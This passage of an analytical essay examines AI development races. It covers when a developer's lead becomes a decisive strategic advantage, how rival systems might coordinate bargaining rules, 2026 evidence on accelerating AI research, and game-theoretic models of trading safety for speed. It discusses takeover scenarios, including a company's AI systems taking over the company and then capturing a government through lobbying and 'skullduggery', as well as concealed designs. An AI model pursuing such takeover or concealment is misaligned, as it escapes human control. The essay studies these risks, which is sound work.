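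In another version, the players negotiated over points instead of squares. On the asymmetric boards, only one player gave up points in 39% of these contracts. When the same models negotiated over squares, 49% of the contracts gave each player the same number of squares. Equal numbers seem to have been a focal point for squares, but much less so for points. The form of an agreement can therefore affect who gains from it, even if the players and their bargaining positions stay the same, so developers might disagree about the form as well as the terms.

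Vague contracts sometimes led to worse results than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with software-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with ordinary-language contracts that a separate model had to interpret. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer further trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed.

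These results offer some hope that AI systems can make credible commitments to each other, since the models accepted contracts 86% of the time. But the benchmark supplied an enforcer that both players had to obey, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Rival developers would first have to agree on an enforcer, and their systems might interpret the same contract differently.

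## When a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage

A leader that has permanently fixed its design still needs the follower to match it. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as the capacity for world domination, can impose its design whatever the follower chooses.

A decisive strategic advantage removes the risk that the developers will fail to coordinate, but only because the follower no longer has a say. A follower with a decent alternative to agreement can normally hold out for better terms, but a dominant leader can make that alternative worthless.

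A developer can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it to take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, suggests that a developer with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Such a leader could also make its system compatible with the follower's, but the follower would then be relying on the leader's goodwill, not on an agreement it could enforce.

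### How short a lead could be decisive

Kokotajlo accepted that AI takeoff would be gradual, but still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. His picture of a gradual takeoff, taken from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was of progress like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Others who expect a gradual takeoff often doubt that one project could get so far ahead, because they expect many projects to advance together, copy each other and unite against a front-runner.

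He started from the claim that a 30-year lead over the rest of the world would have been decisive in the industrial era. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He admits this is an intuition about history. It also concerns a whole country with 30 years of extra progress in every industry, while an AI company might be far ahead in only one.

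Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks in proportion, from 30 years to between 3 years and about 4 months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. For example, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

The leader would also have to keep its lead, and Kokotajlo thought it could do so by hoarding ideas. Critics objected that it would then have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. His toy model shows why it would not. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and nine rivals have 60 different secrets each. The rivals hold 540 secrets together, but each can use only 1,060 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If more ideas mean faster discovery, the leader pulls further ahead.

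Leaks could spoil this, but Kokotajlo did not expect them to become 10 to 100 times more frequent, because they depend on people and institutions that would change little. He also did not expect money to run out quickly, since DeepMind's parent company had funded it through years of losses. He thought a coalition against the leader would be hard to form, and that a successful one would be another project capable of domination.

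In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months of progress equals 5 to 50 years at the old rate. (He gives 15 to 150 years, which would require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times.) A six-month lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later retracted his argument. He still thought that a short lead could be decisive and that such leads were common, but he had misjudged how easily a leader could keep one.

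The mistake was to confuse how many ideas the leader has that the follower lacks with how long the follower needs to catch up. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead. If the follower gains 50 ideas a year, it needs two years to catch up. If progress speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 500 a year, it needs only about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would then need a lead of 1,000 ideas.

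Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. A project's lead behaves this way if every project keeps all its ideas secret. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the lead car's acceleration comes from the wind, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks greatly in time.

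The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own discoveries. Suppose the leader starts with the two-year lead above and gains 2,000 ideas during a tenfold speed-up. Suppose also, to favour the leader, that it keeps all its own discoveries secret and the follower learns only what is public.

| Share of its new ideas that the leader discovers itself | Final lead in ideas | Final lead in time |
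|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 7 months |
| 30% | 700 | 17 months |
| 50% | 1,100 | 26 months |

The lead in ideas grows in every row, but the lead in time grows only in the last row. None of these leads would be decisive by Kokotajlo's standard of a 30-year lead at the old pace. That is 1,500 ideas, or three years of progress at the new pace. To get that far ahead, the leader would have to discover 70% of its new ideas itself.

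Faster progress shortens the lead a developer needs and the lead it already has by the same amount. Kokotajlo writes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a fast takeoff is almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

Even after the retraction, Kokotajlo thought that one corporation would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example, a leader with a 30% share would reach 1,500 ideas after gaining about 4,700 new ones instead of 2,000. A smaller share can be enough if takeoff involves more discoveries and the leader's secrets don't leak in the meantime.

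### Firms and states

Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about who could gain a decisive lead. The *Review* quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power" to gain enough of a technological lead to win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerates. He did not think the same was plausible for smaller entities such as corporations.

A firm that hoards its technology gives up sales. In a very fast-growing economy, it would soon have less money for computing power than rivals that sell their technology and reinvest the proceeds. A firm that could outspend everyone else combined would already make up a large part of the world economy. A government can avoid this problem more easily, because it can tax a booming economy to fund a secret project.

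Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting the country. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken over the company. The company would not need better weapons than the government has, so Christiano's economic objection does not settle the matter. But Kokotajlo did not estimate how likely such a takeover is, and rival firms, courts and officials would have reasons to resist.

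### Copying the leader

A country might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AGI would let countries turn output directly into more labour, so larger economies could grow faster. In his simplest model, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the largest eventually produces almost all of the world's output.

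Trade makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader would need more than half of world output to avoid this. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

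Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle, because taking apart a product or studying a published result is easier than inventing the technology. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers it less likely that a single company could do so, though still "strikingly plausible".

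In the comments on a repost of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that human engineers would still need months or years to copy a product, by which time it would be obsolete. If progress ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of normal progress. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI from six months earlier would be far slower at copying.

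Whether a lead becomes decisive depends heavily on whether followers can buy access to the best AI. Davidson pointed out that if two leading firms compete for customers, foreign companies can rent AI that is nearly the best and use it to copy the leaders' technology. A firm with no close rival would have a strong reason to refuse to sell that access. So a close race between the leaders makes dominance by any one developer less likely, even if everyone else is far behind.

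### Decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND models when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself. Sytsma uses the title term for an early lead that keeps widening, where nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it does not imply that the leader can compel others by force.

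The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Three feedback loops can widen the gaps:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- In a development flywheel, using AI widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI is then used more widely.
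- In a hardware-reinvestment loop, higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI, which improves the AI and raises income again.

The last two can produce lasting dominance even if technology leaks steadily to the follower. Suppose leads in quality and in use would each fade at a rate of 20% a year on their own. When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel makes both leads grow if the product of its two links' strengths exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The leads therefore grow if each link has a strength of 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09, but shrink if each has a strength of 0.1, which gives 0.01.

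Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of these cases involved an intelligence explosion.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The parameter that determines whether there is an intelligence explosion ran from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value produced one. That range guaranteed an intelligence explosion in about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 reached a 100-fold gap. The results support the claim that economic feedback alone can produce extreme dominance, but suggest that this is uncommon.

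The cause of a lead also affects what a follower can do. Sytsma tested countermeasures that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest package, which included restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of cases with one.

An economic advantage could weaken a follower's bargaining position even if the leader never threatened force. A leader with 100 times the follower's income would lose little if their systems failed to reach a deal, unless the follower controlled something the leader could not replace. Davidson's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a strong monopoly on equipment for making advanced chips. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

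### Nuclear deterrence

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state conquer or dictate to another that has nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a tiny economy and 2% of China's population.

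The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the follower's weapons or an almost perfect defence to escape retaliation. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them realistically. The follower could make the strike harder with decoys. It could counter a missile defence by using missiles that change course unpredictably or by smuggling bombs into the leader's cities in advance.

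The leader might not need certainty, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. If we ignore the cost of the attack itself, the strike is worth the risk when the gain from success exceeds (1 − π)D/π. If D is 100, the gain must exceed 100 when π is 50%, but only 11 when π is 90% and about 1 when π is 99%. Better technology could therefore weaken deterrence well before it made a first strike safe. Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate π reliably for an operation that nobody can test.

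The same paper argues that deterrence fails in an AGI race because the loser has no way to retaliate. But this assumes that the winner will dominate in every domain, which Fearon disputes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar claim from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

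Speed is a bigger problem for Fearon's argument. He expects followers to answer each new threat with countermeasures, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that these can take years. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Some countermeasures, such as decoys or smuggled bombs, might be quicker, but Fearon's case is still much stronger for a takeoff that lasts decades than for one that lasts months.

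Deterrence also gives developers less protection than they might want. Companies have no nuclear weapons, so the weaker of two companies in the same country depends on its government and the law. Even a nuclear-armed state can deter an invasion more credibly than it can demand a share of new wealth. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A leader that captured most of the rest could become vastly richer than the follower without taking any of the follower's territory.

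### Sabotage and preventive war

Rivals might instead try to stop the leader before it gained the advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would also probably be too poor to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

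IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a reason for the missing trigger point. The gap between two countries' capabilities is what matters, not who first crosses some threshold. China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. But a small gap could widen quickly once one side automated AI research, so a rival that waited for clear evidence might wait too long.

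In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that states would launch a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. think states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban Missile Crisis. This would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

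Such a war would be the kind of bargaining failure that Fearon traced to unenforceable promises. Suppose two states each hold half of a resource worth 100. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of taking everything and would lose 20 in the fighting, so war is worth 30 to each. Both would rather keep their 50. But if the follower expects to have less than 30 once the leader is dominant, it does better to fight now. The leader can promise to keep sharing equally, but the follower has no reason to believe that promise unless the leader binds itself before it gains the advantage.

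## Whether a lead can allow coordination without dominance

Torges concedes that a lead clear enough to make coordination reliable may also let the leader dominate. If it always did, coordination would be reliable only where the leader didn't need it. But some leads might be long enough for the follower to adapt and still too short for the leader to dominate. A leader could also reassure the follower by making a binding commitment before it is strong enough to dominate, provided the follower can see the commitment in time.

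### Three lengths of time

Torges puts no numbers on this step. One way to reconstruct it uses three lengths of time:

- d is the time from when the leader fixes its design until the follower can see it.
- L is the lead, measured from when the leader fixes its design until the follower's lock-in.
- D is the lead that would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

Coordination without dominance requires a lead, L, between d and D, because the follower can adapt only if L is greater than d, and the leader falls short of dominance only if L is less than D.

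Suppose d is two months and D is six. With a lead of one month, the follower commits itself before it has seen anything, so the race is close. With a lead of four months, it sees the leader's design and has two months left to match it. With a lead of eight months, it can still match, but the leader can impose its design anyway. Any lead between two and six months works. (Strictly, the follower also needs time to retrain its system. If that takes a month, the range starts at three months.)

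Faster progress can eliminate this range. If dominance takes a fixed amount of technological progress, an eightfold speed-up cuts D from six months to about three weeks. The two-month delay need not change, because it depends on when the leader publishes its design and how long outsiders take to test it. If the delay stays the same, a lead in the range would have to be longer than two months but shorter than three weeks, which is impossible. A threefold speed-up is enough to eliminate the range, because it cuts D to two months.

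If both developers speed up, a four-month lead can shrink along with D to about two weeks, as Kokotajlo came to accept. The leader then doesn't dominate, but the follower must choose before it sees the leader's design, so they are in a close race. If only the leader speeds up, it needs just nine more days to make its four-month lead decisive.

These numbers are only illustrations, and D is the hardest of the three to estimate. If Kokotajlo's guess of 30 years at the industrial-era pace is right, a two-month delay leaves some room for coordination until progress is 180 times faster than in the industrial era. Anyone who accepts his guess has little reason to worry about the overlap until late in a fast takeoff.

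### What widens and narrows the range

The leader can cut d to almost nothing by publishing its design as soon as the design is final. Any lead shorter than D would then allow coordination, provided the follower believes the published design is the real one. It may not, because a leader could publish one bargaining rule while training its system on another. Tools that let outsiders verify a design would reduce this doubt, as would the tournaments Torges suggests, in which different laboratories' systems interact during training or before deployment.

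If the follower can retrain its system after deployment, it locks in its design later. Suppose d is two months, D is three weeks, and the follower is two weeks behind. If its design becomes final at release, it has two weeks to react to something it cannot see for two months. If it can retrain for three months after release, it has about three and a half months, which is enough. The follower is still only two weeks behind in capability, so the leader cannot dominate.

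This works only if the leader cannot change its own design as easily as the follower can. Otherwise, the follower may hold out for better terms. The two systems must also avoid a serious clash until the follower has finished retraining.

Secret internal use has the opposite effect. If the leader fixes its design and then uses the system privately for three months, d rises from two months to five. With D at six months, only leads of five to six months still allow coordination without dominance. If the system spends those three months speeding up AI research, D also falls.

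Outsiders can be slow to learn about a developer's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that these models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November, even though METR had extensive access to private data that no rival would get. A system's bargaining rule could be at least as hard to detect from outside.

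### Leads and releases in late 2026

The leading American developers were close together in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was reported to have a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

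The two snapshots show that one release can break a tie, but they are too few to show how often the lead changes. Rivals can also improve quickly. Google went from 157 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September to 166 with Argon. That nine-point gain is larger than the five points by which Fable 5.2 beat October's best scores, though it somewhat exaggerates Google's progress because the Flash models are its lighter product line.

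Releases sometimes came only weeks apart. Mantell and Stewart date OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to March and GPT-5.5 to April, and Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, about six weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer that needs two months to work out how a rival's system bargains may finish after the rival has released the next version. Its findings may then be out of date, since Affonso's comparison found large changes in cooperation between versions at OpenAI and Google.

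It is harder to tell how long developers use their models before releasing them. Google gave Argon to selected partners on 30 September, 13 days before the public release. Its own staff presumably had the model earlier, so 13 days is a minimum.

Chinese developers were further behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could be up to nine months.

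The gap was similar between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, though they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

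China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a much smaller-sounding figure, a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. The two kinds of estimate may not conflict, because a small percentage can represent a lot of progress. On Epoch AI's scale, the rise from 169 to 174 was also about 3%.

Open weights could even reverse the order of moves. The leaders keep their weights private, so a developer that is behind in capability could make the first visible and lasting choice by publishing its own. It cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so publishing them is a fairly credible commitment for that version of the system.

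Measuring the American lead in months can also understate it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack expects computing power to increasingly replace researchers as AI systems take over more research. A lead that had stayed at six months for years could then start to grow.

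### How fast research is accelerating

The best evidence on whether D is shrinking comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

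The table applies these figures to the example above, in which d is two months and D was six months at the old pace.

| Speed of progress | D | Leads that allow coordination without dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 2 to 6 months |
| 1.3 times | 4.6 months | 2 to 4.6 months |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 months | 2 to 3.2 months |
| 3 times | 2 months | None |

Given METR's uncertainty, the range could thus be anything from still fairly wide to nonexistent. The calculation also assumes that D shrinks in proportion to progress on benchmarks. That may be wrong, because dominating rivals would also require factories, weapons or political influence, which may not improve at the same rate.

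Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders cannot check most of the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rule for bargaining would hardly help a rival to build better models, so developers have less reason to keep it secret, though they may still do so out of habit.

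The cause of the speed-up affects whether followers share in it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour alone speeds up software progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress. Allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share to below 50%. If this is right, a follower with good models but little computing power would gain much less than the leader and fall further behind.

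The acceleration may not stop at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten to double overall progress, partly because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase, and partly because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She expects the gains to compound, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If they are right, the fourth row of the table may soon apply instead of the third.

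### What a training delay changes

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

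A delay can therefore change when a developer fixes its design by much more than it changes the developer's lead in capability. Suppose a leader would have fixed its bargaining rule during the delayed training, 12 weeks before the follower's lock-in, and the follower needs eight weeks to see the rule. If the delay cuts the 12 weeks to six, the follower must choose without seeing the leader's rule, even though it has caught up by only a few days in capability. The leader could prevent this by settling and publishing the rule before training starts.

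Limits on internal use appear to slow progress more. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The wait would also give the developer time to show rivals how a new system bargains before that system starts to extend the developer's lead.

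### Which structure fits the industry

Competition between leading American developers most resembles successive deployment, because they release new versions often and each can still change how its next version bargains. But a single round can look like a close race, since gaps of a few weeks or months are not clearly longer than the time it takes to understand a rival's system. If one of these rounds were the last before lock-in, the developers might have to choose without seeing each other's final design.

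The American lead over China is closer to a clear lead. At six months, it is longer than both the two-month delay in the example and the 16 weeks that passed before METR published its finding. It is probably not decisive yet, because by Kokotajlo's standard a lead of six to nine months would be decisive only if progress were 40 to 60 times faster than in the industrial era. Coordination without dominance therefore looks most feasible in this case, provided the American design is visible and the Chinese developer would rather match it than pursue its alternatives.

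Unreleased models make all these judgements less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The broader acceleration appears only when the data include internal models. A follower that relied on public releases might think it was in an ordinary series of product launches while the leader approached a decisive advantage.

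Private models can also cause developers to misjudge who is ahead. Suppose two laboratories are level, and each has a private model three months ahead of its public one. If each compares its own private model with its rival's public model, both conclude that they have a three-month lead. A careful laboratory would allow for its rival's private models, but it would have to guess how good they were. If both guess too low, each may commit to its favourite design and wait for the other to follow, in which case both get nothing in the 3, 2 game.

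## Leads and restraint in races that trade safety for speed

Many people who ask whether a lead helps AI developers coordinate want to know whether developers will agree to give up speed for safety, which is a different problem from Torges's. It can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a deal needs enforcing, unlike a match in Bach or Stravinsky. A lead that settles whose terms to adopt may therefore do nothing to keep developers careful.

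### What decides the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x < 1/2. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

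Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game depends on whether c is smaller or larger than that gain.

| Choices | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

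When c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both were careful. When c is 3, a country that breaks an agreement to be careful gets 5 instead of 6, so it has no reason to cheat. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too, because it then gets 3 instead of 1.

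Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Unlike in Bach or Stravinsky, the players agree on which outcome is best, but each must trust the other to aim for it. Here, a country should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. In general, the threshold is the gain from accelerating divided by c. If c were 20, a probability above 10% would be enough.

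A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier in this model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a loss falling equally on every player cancels out of each player's decision whether to race, so its size deters nobody. The two results are compatible because the loss cancels out when a rival is certain to accelerate, since a country then suffers c whatever it does, but not when the rival might hold back.

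An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates the condition in terms of the probability of doom. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side wins W if the system is aligned, and everyone loses D if it is not. Building alone is worse than pausing when the probability of doom is above W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when that probability is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

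The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But one reader replied that the person in charge might value winning very highly, since aligned superintelligence could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 50%.

A leader's first move has a different effect in each game. Suppose the leader visibly commits to being careful. In the stag hunt above, the follower is careful too, because it gets 6 that way and only 5 by accelerating. In the prisoner's dilemma, it accelerates and gets 7. A leader can therefore set an example only if the danger is already large enough, relative to the prize, for the follower to prefer restraint. Committing to be careful is also harder than committing to B or S, because a lab that pauses this month can resume next month, whereas lock-in can make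 a bargaining rule permanent.

Developers may face both problems at once. If testing two systems for compatibility delays their release, each developer may be tempted to skimp on the tests, even if both want their systems to match.

### How a lead can pay for care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

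A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if its rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, a follower that stays behind expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. It therefore stays behind if

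(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The table shows the result for several leads.

| Leader's advantage, Δ | Safety if enmity is 1 | Safety if enmity is 0.5 | Safety if enmity is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

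Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. With no lead, the leader takes no precautions unless enmity is also zero. A larger lead means the leader can take more care without an agreement, because the follower has too little to gain from catching up.

Knowing the size of the gap can make the race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The chance is 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows both. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, though, the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability (56%) than when each knows both (42%).

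*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes two of these assumptions. The earlier model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the 2022 model, the stronger performer is more likely but not certain to win, and the loser's precautions can also affect the risk of disaster.

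They find that public information makes rivals compete less when it shows they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners when it shows they are close. The harm outweighs the benefit only when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance almost settles who wins. In less decisive races, public information is often safer than private information. Under most parameter values, making a race more decisive either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

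The case for clear leads depends heavily on the loser's precautions. Suppose the leader's safety level is 0.9, the follower's is 0.3, and the leader's level counts for 70% of overall safety. Overall safety is then 0.72, even though the leader is careful. Emery and colleagues find that, for plausible values, risk rises as overall safety depends more on the loser. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team has a reason to rely on the other's precautions.

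### Slowing down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed this would be better, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe.

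When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race no later than the point where a firm would no longer gain by advancing, even if its rival had frozen its own technology. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

This result can fail if a firm learns much too late that its rival has stopped, because racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium. Faster news rules out that equilibrium, but each firm then prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

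Fudenberg and Koh also let firms suspect that a rival is a type that never stops. In a version where stopping at once would be best for both firms, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. With moderate trust, both stopping at once and racing to disaster are equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, faster detection can initially make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other.

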